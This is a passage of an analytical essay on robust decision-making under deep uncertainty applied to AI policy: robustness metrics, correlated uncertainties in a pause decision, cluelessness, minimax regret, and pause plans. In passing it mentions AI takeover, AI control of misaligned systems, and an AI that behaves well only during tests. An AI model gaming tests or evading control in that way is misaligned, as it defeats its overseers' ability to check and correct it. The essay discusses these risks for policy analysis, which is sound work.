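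ENGS 199.20's *Lab 4* (2025), a university course exercise, reconstructs the model. Each year the lake keeps a fifth of its phosphorus and receives about 0.1 units from natural sources, plus whatever the town adds. Once the lake passes the threshold, recycling within it adds another 0.25 units a year.

If the town adds a steady amount *L* each year, and we ignore random variation, the concentration settles at:

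- Clear lake: (0.1 + *L*) / 0.8
- Cloudy lake: (0.35 + *L*) / 0.8

If the threshold is 0.8, the lake stays clear as long as *L* is below 0.54, but if it turns cloudy, the town has to cut *L* below 0.29 to clear it. If the threshold is 0.3, the lake stays clear only while *L* is below 0.14. A cloudy lake would stay cloudy forever, because it would settle at about 0.44 even if the town stopped polluting.

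The town's scientists think that the threshold lies between 0.3 and 0.9, most likely near 0.8. If the town trusts them completely, its optimal strategy is to start at 0.31 units a year and increase from there, with a safety margin. If the true threshold is 0.3, this strategy ruins the lake in the first year, before the town has had time to learn anything. A more cautious strategy starts at 0.01 units, increases more slowly and keeps a larger margin. The exercise gives these values over 100 years, in units where a cloudy lake costs the town 10 points a year and later years count for less:

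| Strategy | Threshold is 0.9 | Threshold is 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal if the scientists are right | 15.2 | −310.8 |
| Cautious | 7.3 | −17.4 |

The instructor could not fully reproduce the original results and read the cautious strategy off a chart, so these figures are approximate. Caution leaves the town about 8 points worse off if the threshold is high and about 293 points better off if it is low. If these were the only two possibilities, the cautious strategy would be better if the low threshold had a probability above about 2.6%.

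The scientists estimate the probability of a threshold below 0.4 at well under 1%, so the other strategy is optimal under that estimate. The choice therefore depends on how far the town trusts the estimate. If the town thinks there is a one-in-ten chance that its scientists have badly misjudged the lake, and that a low threshold would then be as likely as a high one, the probability of a low threshold rises to about 5%, which is enough to make the cautious strategy better.

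The *precautionary principle*, in a strict form, would tell the town to plan for the lowest possible threshold. It could then never add more than 0.14 units a year, even though a lake with a threshold of 0.9 could take 0.62. Lempert and Collins compare the optimal and precautionary approaches with three ways of being robust:

- giving up some performance under the best estimate in order to depend less on assumptions
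- looking for acceptable results over a wide range of futures
- keeping options open

All three pointed to similar strategies. Lempert and Collins conclude that robust strategies may be preferable to optimal ones when the uncertainty is deep enough and there are enough alternatives. The number of alternatives matters because a town that could only choose between the two strategies in the table would have to give up half the benefits of development to be safe. With more strategies available, it has a better chance of finding one that is nearly as safe and gives up less of the benefits. They also think that robust methods keep the spirit of the precautionary principle while avoiding some of its problems.

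### When measures of robustness disagree

The three approaches agreed about the lake, but different definitions of robustness often pick different strategies. McPhail, Maier and colleagues, in *Robustness Metrics*, explain why. Every measure involves three choices:

- **What to record for each future.** This could be the plan's actual result, whether the result is acceptable, or the plan's *regret*, which is how far it falls short of the best available plan in that future.
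- **Which futures to count.** A cautious planner might count only the worst one, while another planner counts them all.
- **How to combine the results.** The planner could take an average, for example, or measure how much the results vary.

They applied ten measures to three cases. The first was the water supply of southern Adelaide, Australia, with 72 plans and 125 futures. The second was Lake Como in Italy, with 19 ways of operating the lake and 28 futures, scored separately for flooding and irrigation. The third was the Waas, an imaginary river based on part of the Rhine delta, with 11 plans and 3,000 futures. For each pair of measures, they calculated how often both measures ranked two plans in the same order. A score of 100% means identical rankings and 0% means opposite ones.

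| Measures compared | Adelaide supply | Como flooding | Como irrigation | Waas flood damage | Waas casualties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average result and largest regret | 95% | 95% | 94% | 100% | 89% |
| Worst result and largest regret | 46% | 98% | 90% | 98% | 89% |
| Worst result and best result | 49% | 49% | 68% | 95% | 82% |
| Largest regret and shortfalls below the plan's own median | 63% | 97% | 6% | 87% | 89% |

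Ranking plans by their worst result and ranking them by their largest regret are both standard cautious methods. The two rankings agreed on 98% of comparisons for flooding at Lake Como but on only 46% for Adelaide. The low figure comes largely from ties rather than opposite rankings. In the worst future, many of the Adelaide plans fell short of demand every year, so ranking by worst result gave planners almost no basis for choosing among them.

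Ranking AI policies by their worst result could easily produce a tie. If every available policy leads to extinction in the worst future, they all rank equally, even if some do much better in every other future.

The 6% for irrigation is a real conflict, since the rankings were almost reversed. The measure penalises a plan for results below its own median, so it rewards consistency. A plan that always meets 40% of demand has no such shortfalls, so it would rank above a plan that meets between 60% and 95%, even though the second plan dominates it by doing better in every future. A planner who wants steady results should also look at the average.

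McPhail and colleagues found that how results were combined usually influenced the rankings most. They also found that measures were more likely to agree when one plan was consistently better than another. They report that a 2015 comparison by Herman and colleagues also found that the choice of measure could significantly affect which plan came out best, though two regret-based measures tended to agree.

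*How robust is a robust policy?* compares five measures of robustness for a European energy policy and recommends using several at once. This is sensible, but people should agree on the measures before they see the results. Otherwise each side can pick a measure that favours the policy it already wanted.

### What has been done for AI

People have proposed using these methods for AI policy since at least 2023. They usually suggest simulating AI companies, governments and the public as separate agents who respond to one another. The uncertainties would include how fast AI improves, how much computing power the most advanced systems need, how many secret projects exist, and how willing the public is to resist. The options would include audits, licences, monitoring of the chip supply and money for safety research. Analysts would test combinations of these options in tens of thousands of simulated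 futures and look for the conditions in which they fail.

Such a study could report p(doom), accidents, the pace of progress, the cost of regulation and the distribution of benefits as separate measures, so that people with different values could see the trade-offs in each policy.

No one had done a study of this kind when the early proposals appeared, and in 2026 its proponents still knew of no one doing one. In related work, the RAND models of an AI race vary a few quantities to show when countries would cooperate, and other analysts compare policies against a handful of written scenarios. Neither goes through the full cycle of testing strategies in thousands of futures, finding where they fail and revising them.

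AI has made such studies easier to start. In March 2026, Pei and colleagues used ChatGPT 5.2 Instant to turn plain-language descriptions of a problem into working simulation code. They tested this on the lake problem and on a wind-power company bidding in an electricity market, and got acceptable models after a few rounds of human correction. The lake problem was an easy test because a standard version of its code is public and may have been in the AI's training data. They chose the electricity market partly because earlier researchers had modelled it in different ways.

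The main obstacle is finding a suitable model, not writing the code. The Bureau of Reclamation had an established model of the Colorado, which engineers can check against measured flows and reservoir levels. Nobody has a comparable model of how a pause would affect a rival's behaviour, or of how much an extra year of safety research would reduce the risk of losing control. Analysts could try many values for these effects, as in the miniature example, and could use several models with different structures. But if all the models left out the same mechanism, running them more times would not reveal it.

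Signposts are also harder to find for AI. Anyone can measure the level of Lake Mead, but an AI company may hide a dangerous new capability, and a government may hide its whole project. The warning might then come too late to act on. A policy such as "pause when AI can automate its own research" needs someone who can detect that ability, a trigger set well before it becomes dangerous, and a way to stop quickly. If any of these is missing, the policy is more like the town's plan to keep polluting until the lake shows signs of trouble.

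Another risk is that if many organisations rely on the same simulation, a single omission could leave all of them unprepared at once. Today their mistakes are partly independent, so one group may be prepared for an event that surprises the others.

A useful first study could examine a single decision, such as whether a leading company should delay a release by six months. Analysts could ask supporters and opponents of the delay to agree on the range of values to test for each uncertainty. The uncertainties might be the chance that the system is unsafe, the chance that six months of testing would reveal the problem, the company's lead over its nearest rival, and the rival's safety standards. The two sides could then see which combinations of values make the delay backfire, and look for evidence about those first.

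## Which futures are counted, and which uncertainties move together

A study of the six-month delay would begin with both sides agreeing on a range of values for each uncertain quantity. The choice of ranges can determine the result before anyone runs a model, because a policy may do well in a narrow range and badly in a wide one. The analysts also have to decide how much weight to give each future, and whether the uncertain quantities vary independently or together. People who call an AI policy right "on any reasonable estimate" have made the same decisions, often without noticing.

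### Every estimate in which range?

"All estimates" always means all the estimates in some range. The safeguard that breaks even at a 9.1% probability of danger is better at every probability from 10% to 50%, so it is better on all reasonable estimates if they all fall within that range.

The surveys don't support a range like that, since even the safety specialists' answers at the February 2026 summit started below 10%. A range that includes everyone in the debate will often contain the break-even probability, and narrowing it to exclude that probability may leave out the people the argument was supposed to persuade.

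The range of futures tested can also determine which of two plans performs better. *Impact of Scenario Selection on Robustness* (McPhail, Maier and colleagues, 2020) describes an earlier experiment in airport planning. A fixed plan did better than an adaptive one when the analysts tested only a narrow range of future demand, but the adaptive plan did better when they widened the range. Presumably flexibility costs money and pays for itself only if demand differs greatly from the forecast.

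Reis and Shortridge (2020), in *Impact of Uncertainty Parameter Distribution on Robust Decision Making Outcomes*, tested how such choices affect an RDM analysis of a reservoir system in Ethiopia. They ran the analysis under four sets of assumptions about future climate and economic conditions. One set gave every value in a range the same chance, another favoured values near the middle, and the other two repeated these with wider ranges. For each set, they measured how much of farmers' water demand the reservoirs would meet and whether the investment would pay.

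The wider ranges gave lower robustness scores. The assumed distribution could also change which conditions the analysis identified as dangerous for the most robust plan. Reis and Shortridge recommend wide ranges with every value equally likely. This is good advice for finding failures because it puts many tests in the extreme corners, but it isn't a reason to think those corners are as likely as the middle.

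### Counting futures equally

Scoring a policy by the share of futures in which it gives acceptable results amounts to treating those futures as equally likely. According to *Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad, 2022), a 1972 paper that helped introduce robustness into planning acknowledged that its measure was equivalent to assuming equal probabilities and caring only about whether the result was acceptable.

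The effect of weighting futures equally depends on how the analysts space them. Suppose they test the safeguard at probabilities of danger from 0.1% to 50%. They could move up in equal steps (1%, 2%, 3% and so on) or in equal ratios (1%, 2%, 4% and so on). Equal ratios are a natural choice when people's estimates differ by a factor of hundreds.

| Spacing of the tested probabilities | Share of futures in which the safeguard is better |
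|---|---|
| Equal steps | 82% |
| Equal ratios | 27% |

The payoffs and the range are the same in both rows, and every tested future counts equally in each. Yet a supporter of the safeguard could cite one row to report that it wins in most futures, and an opponent could cite the other to report that it loses in most.

The choice of futures may affect how plans rank less than it affects their robustness scores. McPhail and colleagues tested 4,611 pollution plans for the imaginary lake, using 18,000 futures in sets of 20 to 100. Some sets covered the range evenly, some clustered around four distinct futures, and some ran in a line from the best conditions to the worst. Changing the pattern typically changed a plan's robustness score by more than 10% but usually had little effect on how the plans ranked.

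The researchers warn that these results are probably specific to the lake. The plans also differed only in how much pollution they allowed each year, and an algorithm had already selected them for doing well in a reference future. Racing and pausing differ much more than two pollution schedules do, so their ranking could easily be less stable.

### Whether a test can be neutral

Planners often call a test "scenario-neutral" if it starts by treating every combination of conditions as equally likely and leaves likelihood until later. In 2020 Julianne Quinn and colleagues asked whether such tests are really neutral. They modelled how drought affects hundreds of holders of water rights in the Upper Colorado River Basin, and repeated the analysis with four sets of futures. According to the science news magazine Eos, these included futures based on climate projections, futures based on reconstructions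 of the climate before records began, and supposedly neutral futures centred on the past century.

An earlier version of the work, the 2019 talk *The deep uncertainties of designing scenarios to assess vulnerabilities under deep uncertainty*, covered more than 100 water users and used five designs. Two spread conditions evenly and independently around present values, over different ranges. Two others based their ranges and correlations on evidence, one from past climates and the other from climate models. The fifth spread values evenly and independently across the combined range of the other four.

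In the 2020 study, the pattern of shortages among users differed starkly between designs, as did the conditions planners would be advised to monitor. Quinn and colleagues recommend using several competing designs. Reed (2020), in *Exploring How Our Models and Modelling Shape Scenario Discovery*, concludes that there is no strictly neutral way to explore such problems. In particular, treating two conditions as independent is a substantive claim that knowing one gives no information about the other.

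An analyst could put explicit probabilities on the futures instead. In 2020 the climate researchers Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters recommended a single set of best-estimate probabilities for future emissions. Lawrence, Haasnoot and Lempert (2020), in *Climate change*, replied that a single set could give decision-makers a false sense of certainty and lead to costly adjustments if the world developed differently than expected.

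Analysts can also show how the answer changes with the probabilities. In a study that Mogensen and Thorstad describe, David Robalino and Robert Lempert compared a carbon tax with a combination of taxes and technology subsidies. They drew a map whose axes were the chance that climate change does great damage and the chance that the economy departs from textbook assumptions about learning and economies of scale. The combination was better when both probabilities were moderate or high. Readers could find their own estimates on the map, so they didn't have to accept the analysts' weights.

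### A pause with two uncertainties

Suppose the risk of catastrophe without a pause is either 10% or 60%, and a pause would remove either 10% or 50% of that risk. These numbers are made up. The table shows how many percentage points of risk the pause removes in each case.

| Risk without a pause | Pause removes 10% of the risk | Pause removes 50% of the risk |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 | 5 |
| 60% | 6 | 30 |

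Suppose also that everyone agrees that the two levels of risk are equally likely, and that the two levels of effectiveness are too. They still don't know how much risk the pause would remove on average, because that depends on which level of risk goes with which level of effectiveness. If the pause's drawbacks are as bad as an eight-point increase in the risk of catastrophe, the decision whether to pause also depends on how the levels are paired.

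| How the uncertainties are related | Average risk removed | Worth a cost of 8 points? |
|---|---|---|
| Independent, so all four cases are equally likely | 10.5 points | Yes |
| High risk goes with low effectiveness | 5.5 points | No |
| High risk goes with high effectiveness | 15.5 points | Yes |

Two people could therefore both put p(doom) at 35% if there is no pause, both expect a pause to remove 30% of the risk, and still disagree about whether to pause.

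The average of a product equals the product of the averages plus the *covariance*, which measures how far two quantities move together. Here the product of the averages is 35% × 30%, or 10.5 points. If *c* is the correlation, which ranges from −1 to 1, the covariance is 5*c* points, so the pause removes 10.5 + 5*c* points on average. The pause is worthwhile if *c* is above −0.5. Equivalently, it is not worthwhile if a high risk would make you more than 75% sure that the pause is the less effective kind.

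### When correlation matters

A claim that has been shown to hold in every joint combination holds however the uncertainties are correlated. If the pause subtracted only half a point, it would be worthwhile in all four cases and therefore on average, however likely each case was, by the same reasoning as in the dominance proof. A claim that fails in only one combination can still hold if a strong correlation rules that combination out, but anyone relying on this has to defend leaving it out.

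Correlation between uncertainties can undermine a claim about averages when the uncertainties multiply or otherwise interact, but not when their effects add up. For example, if a pause removes either 2 or 10 points of accident risk and either 1 or 3 points of misuse risk, with each value equally likely, it removes 8 points on average whatever the correlation.

Correlated uncertainties can also undermine claims about *most* futures, and the share of futures in which a policy is worthwhile can move in the opposite direction from its average benefit. Suppose the pause in the first table is worthwhile only if it removes more than 4 points of risk. If the uncertainties are independent, it is worthwhile in three of the four cases. If high risk goes with low effectiveness, only the cases where it removes 5 or 6 points can occur, so it is always worthwhile. If high risk goes with high effectiveness,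 only the cases where it removes 1 or 30 points can occur, so it is worthwhile half the time, even though its average risk reduction is the largest of the three.

Analysts who vary one factor at a time can miss the combination that makes a claim false. Suppose again that a pause is worthwhile only if it removes more than 4 percentage points of risk. If the risk is 60% and the pause removes half of it, that is 30 points. If only the risk is lower, at 10%, the pause removes 5 points. If only its effectiveness is lower, so that it removes a tenth of the risk, it removes 6. The pause is worthwhile in all three cases. But if both are low, it removes only 1 point, and varying one factor at a time doesn't test that case.

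The opposite mistake is to test only the extremes together. When McPhail and colleagues arranged futures in a line from best to worst, they were copying a common practice in which planners pair the lowest water supply with the highest demand, the next lowest with the next highest, and so on. This assumes that supply and demand are perfectly correlated. Someone who writes one AI scenario in which everything goes well and another in which everything goes badly makes the same kind of assumption, and learns nothing about the mixed cases.

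### Correlations that might matter for AI

Nobody appears to have measured how the main uncertainties about a pause are related, so what follows is mostly conjecture.

The difficulty of alignment probably affects both the risk and how much safety research achieves. If alignment is extremely hard, the risk is high and an extra year of research may achieve little. High risk would then go with low effectiveness, and in that case the eight-point pause fails. If the danger instead comes mainly from haste, because companies know what precautions to take but skip them to save time, high risk would go with high effectiveness. Whether the danger comes from difficulty or haste could matter more than whether p(doom) is 20% or 40%.

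Competition could also link the risk to the benefit of a pause. In an intense race, developers cut more corners, so the risk is higher. A pause by one company would probably do less good then, because its rivals would carry on, but a pause that bound all of them might do more good than usual, because it would remove the pressure that made the race dangerous. The correlation between risk and benefit may therefore be negative for a pause by one company and positive for a pause by all of them.

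The evidence that fast progress goes with high risk is slightly better, though it is expert judgement rather than measurement. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel thought an AI catastrophe five times as likely if progress is rapid as if it is slow. Fast progress might also make a pause less effective, for instance because warnings would come too late, but this is only a guess.

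### Is "good enough in most futures" a sound rule?

*Satisficing* means settling for an option that is good enough instead of looking for the best one. The norm of *robust satisficing* says to choose the option that is good enough over the widest range of futures or probabilities. The philosophers Mogensen and Thorstad examine whether people should follow this norm under deep uncertainty.

They see the main appeal of robust satisficing as protection against a bad guess. The policy that looks best on your best estimate may be disastrous on other estimates that the evidence doesn't exclude. Other rules for choosing when estimates conflict seem to give too much weight to a few of them. E-admissibility permits an option if it is best on even one estimate, and maximin expected value judges each option by the estimate on which it does worst. Robust satisficing instead considers how large a share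 of the estimates make each option acceptable.

It is hard to say how much of the committee that is. When the members represent every probability from 0% to 50%, they can't be counted one by one, so the rule needs another way to measure the size of a group. If that measure is itself a probability, an objection from Leonard Savage applies. Someone who gives a 50% chance that the right estimate is 10%, and a 50% chance that it is 60%, should act on 35%. That person therefore has a precise p(doom), but the rule was meant for people who don't.

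Mogensen and Thorstad reply that the evidence may be so vague that no single probability is correct, even for an ideal reasoner. The committee members would then not represent candidates for the correct probability, so the share of them who approve of an option would not be the probability of anything. Mogensen and Thorstad are unsure how persuasive this reply is, partly because planners often call the probabilities "unknown", which suggests that correct ones exist.

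The reply also can't be used when the committee's members are futures rather than probabilities, because exactly one future will happen. Most RDM studies count futures, and Mogensen and Thorstad find it harder to defend those studies against the charge that they implicitly use probabilities.

They also ask why a planner should look for options that are good enough in most futures rather than the option that is *best* in most futures. They answer with an example from voting. Suppose 40% of voters prefer a carbon tax and 60% prefer a tax combined with subsidies, so the combination wins. If the ballot instead lists two versions of the combination and its supporters split evenly, each version gets 30% and the tax alone wins. Voters could avoid this result by approving every option they find acceptable. The same problem could easily arise for AI, because anyone can divide "a pause" into a three-month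 pause, a six-month pause and so on.

This advantage requires a fixed standard for what is acceptable. RDM studies usually measure regret, so whether a policy is acceptable depends on which other options are on the list. Mogensen and Thorstad think a fixed standard is also better suited to catastrophes. If everybody were going to die whatever we did, every policy would have zero regret, but we would still call the result a catastrophe. But they don't claim to have shown that robust satisficing is the best rule, since other voting methods might do better.

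Experience cannot settle the matter yet either, because planners have used these methods for only a few decades, on decisions whose effects may last for centuries.

### Cluelessness

A table of futures contains only effects somebody has thought of, but many actions have large effects nobody can foresee. The philosopher Hilary Greaves distinguished two versions of this problem in *Cluelessness* (2016).

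Greaves calls one version *simple* cluelessness. Helping someone across a road slightly delays the traffic. That may change which children people conceive, and so all of later history. You have no more reason to expect a future tyrant than a future saint, so it seems reasonable to ignore these effects.

In *complex* cluelessness, we have systematic reasons on both sides and no clear way to weigh them. For example, saving children from malaria may affect the size of a population for generations, and there are serious arguments both that this would be good and that it would be bad. Arguments about an AI pause look more like this than like the traffic example. A pause gives researchers more time, but it may also help a less careful developer catch up. We don't know how strong either reason is, so we can't assume that they balance.

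### Possibilities nobody has thought of

An impartial altruist wants the best total outcome for everyone, wherever and whenever they live. In *3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, DiGiovanni (2025) argues that this aim alone gives such a person no reason to prefer one strategy to another.

The argument begins with *unawareness*, which means failing to think of possibilities that matter to the choice. Any list of possible futures needs a final entry for everything the list leaves out, and we know very little about what it contains. The other entries are also vague. "Misaligned AI takes over", for instance, covers both an AI that fills the reachable universe with paperclips and one that leaves humans 1% of it.

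The possibilities we have discovered may be a poor guide to the ones we have missed, because people don't discover possibilities at random. They find them through their interests, friends and reading, and someone who likes taking action may notice more reasons to act. We don't know which way these biases point overall.

DiGiovanni therefore represents our beliefs with a very wide set of probability distributions, and counts one strategy as better than another only if it has the higher expected value under all of them. DiGiovanni's example is work on *AI control*, which tries to keep AI systems from doing harm even if they are misaligned. To be confident that this work does good overall, we would have to know that preventing an AI takeover improves the future, all things considered. We would also have to know that the work makes a takeover less likely without doing greater harm some other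 way. It might, for example, make companies complacent or help speed up AI.

In an illustrative model, DiGiovanni lets the work change the probability that AI takes over and colonises space by anything from −2 to +1 percentage points. With ranges like this, the work does good under some assumptions and harm under others. DiGiovanni says the numbers are "pulled out of thin air", and that this is the point, because we have no reason to choose narrower ranges.

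The rule for comparing strategies is essentially maximality, which comes closer to requiring dominance as the set of probability functions gets wider. Greaves and William MacAskill think a reasonable set would be narrower. In a passage that DiGiovanni quotes, they doubt that it would contain even one function on which work on AI risk saves as few as 0.001 lives per $100. DiGiovanni replies that they underestimate how often such work could backfire, so this dispute is also about which functions belong in the set.

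For simplicity, the model also assumes that the details of the different outcomes are independent, so any version of an AI takeover can be paired with any version of a future under human control. If some of those pairings are impossible, the range of results may be narrower than it looks, and the work might even be better in every remaining case.

Another reply is that unknown effects cancel out, since we don't know their direction. DiGiovanni rejects this because not knowing the direction of an effect is different from knowing that it averages zero. Learning about one new danger should also change what we expect of the others, though by how much is unclear. Someone willing to use precise probabilities can answer that zero is still the most sensible estimate, so the disagreement is about whether a best guess based on little evidence should guide action.

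Critics also object that the argument proves too much. You can't list everything that might happen if you eat a sandwich, but you still have good reason to eat it. Defenders answer that we understand how sandwiches work and have a long record of eating them safely, whereas nobody has a record of improving the whole future of the universe. That difference is real but one of degree, and geopolitical forecasters already make useful predictions in unfamiliar situations. The objection gives DiGiovanni reason to say how much knowledge would be enough, though it does not show that our knowledge of the far future meets that standard.

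The debate is still active. Aldred and Tremlett (2026) report in *Results* that an online competition for critiques of cluelessness attracted 76 essays. Elliott Thornley won first prize for an essay about "third actions and mixed actions". The judges, who included Mogensen and DiGiovanni, decided not to award an additional prize of up to $50,000.

DiGiovanni (2025) warns in *Resource guide* that "clueless" has several meanings in this literature. The strong conclusion applies only to total consequences for everyone, everywhere. A government that mainly wants its own citizens to survive the next 20 years has a much narrower aim, so fewer unknown possibilities could reverse its decision. For an impartial altruist, DiGiovanni's argument would count equally against any claim that racing, pausing or leaving AI alone has the best consequences overall.

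## How leaving out options can make a strategy look best

Even if strategy A dominates strategy B, A may not be the best strategy, because an option left out of the comparison could be better than both. A would still dominate B. For example, showing that building advanced AI now is better than never building it does not show that we should build it now, because we could also build it later or in a different way.

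### Now or never

In the made-up table below, state A again means that today's methods can control advanced AI, and state B means that they cannot.

| Option | State A | State B |
|---|---|---|
| Build now | 100 | 0 |
| Never build | 30 | 30 |
| Delay ten years | 90 | 45 |
| Release in stages | 97 | 15 |
| Release if it passes tests, otherwise delay ten years | 98 | 35 |

The tests in the last row subtract one point. A controllable system passes them 90% of the time, and an uncontrollable one passes 20% of the time. The policy is therefore worth 90% × 100 + 10% × 90 − 1 = 98 in state A and 80% × 45 − 1 = 35 in state B.

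If the only alternative is never building, building now is better whenever the probability of state B is below 70%. If the ten-year delay is also an option, building now is best only below about 18%. If the tests are included too, it is best only below about 5%. The value of building now is the same in all three comparisons.

Adding an option can also end a disagreement. Without the tests, someone who puts the probability of state B at 10% would build now, and someone who puts it at 25% would delay. With the tests available, both would choose them, because the tests are the best option at any probability from about 5% to 44%. Adding staged release doesn't change this because the tests dominate it, though it might have been the best option with other numbers.

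### Minimax regret

When people compare options by expected value, a new option can take first place but cannot change the order of the others. A new option can change that order under *minimax regret*, a rule that picks the option whose largest regret in any state is smallest. Regret is again the shortfall from the best result available in that state.

| Option | State 1 | State 2 | Largest regret without C | Largest regret with C |
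|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 5 | 12 |
| B | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| C | 0 | 12 | – | 10 |

With only A and B, A falls 5 points short of the best result in state 2 and B falls 6 short in state 1, so the rule picks A. Adding option C raises the best result in state 2 from 5 to 12. A could now fall 12 points short, B 7 and C 10, so the rule picks B, although nobody chose C and the payoffs of A and B have not changed.

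This reversal is possible only because each option is better than the other in one state. If A dominated B, A would be at least as close as B to the best result in every state, however high that result was.

*Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (Anderson and Zachary, 2022) proves that any option which is the single best in some state can become the minimax regret choice if someone adds the right extra option. Even C becomes the choice if we add a fourth option that pays −5 in state 1 and 20 in state 2, because the largest regrets of the four are then 20, 15, 10 and 15. People can therefore manipulate the result by proposing an option they don't expect anyone to choose. This matters in practice because the UK's National Grid has used minimax regret in its yearly decisions about which parts of the electricity network to reinforce. Measuring regret against the median option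 instead of the best one makes such manipulation harder.

The rule can also go round in circles. Suppose three policies pay as follows:

| Policy | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Y | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| Z | 2 | 3 | 0 |

Given only two policies, the rule picks Y over X, Z over Y, and X over Z. A committee that eliminated one policy at a time could end up with any of the three, depending on which two it compared first.

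Another of Anderson and Zachary's examples shows that planners following the rule can choose differently when they decide on measures together instead of separately. Suppose a safety measure loses 3 points in one state and gains 4 in the other. If planners consider it alone, the largest regret is 3 for adopting it and 4 for going without it, so they adopt it. They would adopt a second measure with the same payoffs for the same reason. But if they consider the two together, the largest regret is 6 for adopting both, 8 for adopting neither and 4 for adopting one, so they adopt only one.

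Averaging regret over the states, weighted by their probabilities, avoids the reversals. When a new option raises the best result in some state, every existing option's average regret rises by the same amount, so their order stays the same. Anderson and Zachary prove that, under mild assumptions, a regret-based rule can be unaffected by unchosen options only if it is equivalent to minimising expected cost under some set of probabilities. This is a problem for anyone who adopted minimax regret to avoid arguing about p(doom), because avoiding the reversals means choosing as if they had assigned probabilities to the states.

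### Is the reversal a defect?

Suppose you order chocolate cake from a menu of chocolate cake, lemon cake and ice cream. The waiter says there is no ice cream, and you switch to lemon cake. The problem set *Decisions Under Ignorance* uses a similar order to illustrate a condition due to the statistician Herman Chernoff: if you would choose an option from a long list, you should still be willing to choose it from a shorter list that includes it. Minimax regret violates this condition, since it picks B from the list of three but A when C is removed.

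One defence is that the list of options can itself be informative. A diner who sees frogs' legs on the menu may decide that the kitchen is a serious one and order the steak instead of the salmon. If a rival government offers to accept inspections, a treaty becomes possible, and we also learn that the rival is more willing to cooperate than we thought. But we should account for such information by changing the probabilities or payoffs in the table, and minimax regret reverses the order of A and B even when those stay the same.

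A better defence is that people judge a decision by what was possible. Getting nothing in state 2 looks like a small failure if nobody could have got more than 5, and a serious one if 12 was available. A government that expects a public inquiry to judge it this way has a reason to move from A to B. On this view, "nothing, when 12 was possible" is a different outcome from "nothing, when 5 was possible", so the payoffs have changed. Baccelli and Mongin (2021), in *Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?*, examine defences of this type. The risk is that if every change in the list creates new outcomes, no choice could break Chernoff's condition. The defence also works better for blame than for welfare, because people who die in a catastrophe are no worse off if somebody could have prevented it.

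Adding an option that does not beat the best existing option in any state cannot change the minimax regret choice, unless the rule picks the new option itself. *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) uses a version of this condition as one of the axioms for a minimax regret rule. An analyst using the rule can therefore ignore most minor variants of a policy and should look hardest for options that would be the best in some state.

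The rule also has to cover options that disappear. Suppose a government plans to carry out B while C is still possible. C then lapses, and when the government recalculates with only A and B, it switches to A, although it has learned nothing new about the world. Halpern and Leung (2016), in *Minimizing Regret in Dynamic Decision Problems*, show that leaving lost opportunities out of the calculation can produce procrastination, in which someone plans to start work tomorrow and then makes the same plan the next day. They prove that such reversals do not occur if people keep lost opportunities in the calculation and learn nothing new. The drawback is that a government would have to keep comparing its policies with a treaty it can no longer sign.

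### Policies that respond to evidence

Testing a system and then deciding whether to release it is a separate option from releasing it or delaying it, so it needs its own row in the table. Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, gives a simple example of what can be lost by leaving it out. A project costs 1 unit now, cannot be undone, and later pays either 4 units or nothing, with equal chances. Its expected gain is 1 unit, so the project is worth doing if the choice is now or never.

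Now suppose that waiting for one period reveals whether the project is good. Anyone who waits will go ahead only if it is, for an expected gain of half of 3, or 1.5 units. If a gain one period later counts for 90% as much, waiting is worth 1.35 units, which is more than going ahead at once is worth. Waiting without learning anything would be worth only 0.9. If later gains counted for less than two-thirds as much as present ones, going ahead immediately would be better, even though waiting would still reveal the answer. In later work on superintelligence, Bostrom similarly asks when to build it instead of whether to.

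The case for waiting to release an AI system therefore depends on how much developers would learn by waiting. If controllable and uncontrollable systems each passed the tests half the time, the testing policy in the first table would be worth 94 in state A and 21.5 in state B. At every probability, either building now or delaying would then be better than testing. A free test that never made a mistake would be worth 100 and 45, and would dominate every other option in the table. Real tests fall somewhere in between, and an AI that behaves well only during tests could make them closer to useless.

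"Release the system only if it is safe" is not a policy of this kind, because nobody can carry it out without knowing whether the system is safe. Halpern and Leung define a plan so that it must prescribe the same action in any two situations the decision-maker cannot tell apart. "Release the system only if it passes these tests" meets that requirement.

### Options that somebody can carry out

A hiker, Jane, comes to a fast-flowing creek. She can wade across, look for an easier crossing upstream or turn back. Wading across would be best, and she is able to do it, but she seriously doubts that she can. *What are our options? (again)* quotes this example from the philosopher Brian Hedden, who thinks Jane should not wade across. One explanation is that Jane can decide only to *try* to cross, and trying includes the possibility of being swept away.

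"A perfectly enforced global pause" and "campaign for a pause" differ in the same way. *AI 2040*, a July 2026 scenario from the AI Futures Project, describes a plan in which the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence until 2040. The project calls this Plan A and presents it as a recommendation, not a prediction. In their introduction to an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, who helped create the scenario, Rodriguez and Cox (2026) report that the team gives Plan A or something like it a 5–20% chance of happening. Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15% even if it happens.

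Suppose the risk without Plan A is 60%, a made-up figure consistent with Kokotajlo's view that AIs would more likely than not turn on us under current conditions. Plan A would then lower the risk by 45 percentage points. A campaign that made Plan A one percentage point more likely would lower the risk by 0.45 points, so if its side effects raised the risk by half a point, it would do more harm than good even though the plan itself is good. The 5–20% estimate doesn't answer this either, because a campaigner needs to know how much the campaign would change that chance.

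Different people also have different options. *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) sorts plans by how much political will they need. Plan A, the most demanding, uses strong international cooperation to gain about ten years for safety work. In Plan B the US government secures one to three years. In Plan C a leading company uses a lead of two to nine months, and in Plan D a small team inside a company does what it can with little support. A safety team choosing how to use its computing budget has to take the level of political will as given. A president can do more to change it, so the president's table should show political will partly as a result of the choice.

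Including an impossible option can even change which of two possible options a planner chooses. If option C in the regret example were a perfectly enforced global pause that nobody could bring about, a planner would choose B with C in the table and A without it.

Calling an option impossible is also an easy way to leave it out. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the AI Futures Project's researchers think that people can slow the development of superintelligence but cannot prevent it, so "never build" is missing from their list. Kokotajlo compares Plan A to playing Russian roulette with everyone but defends it by saying that every alternative is worse. Readers soon suggested more alternatives, such as dismantling the supply chain for advanced chips. Feasibility is usually a matter of degree, so it is safer to include an attempt at each alternative, with an estimate of its chance of success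 and of what happens if it fails. Kokotajlo has more recently recommended an attempt of this kind. He says the United States should first regulate its own companies, which it could begin without anyone else's agreement, and then invite China to match it.

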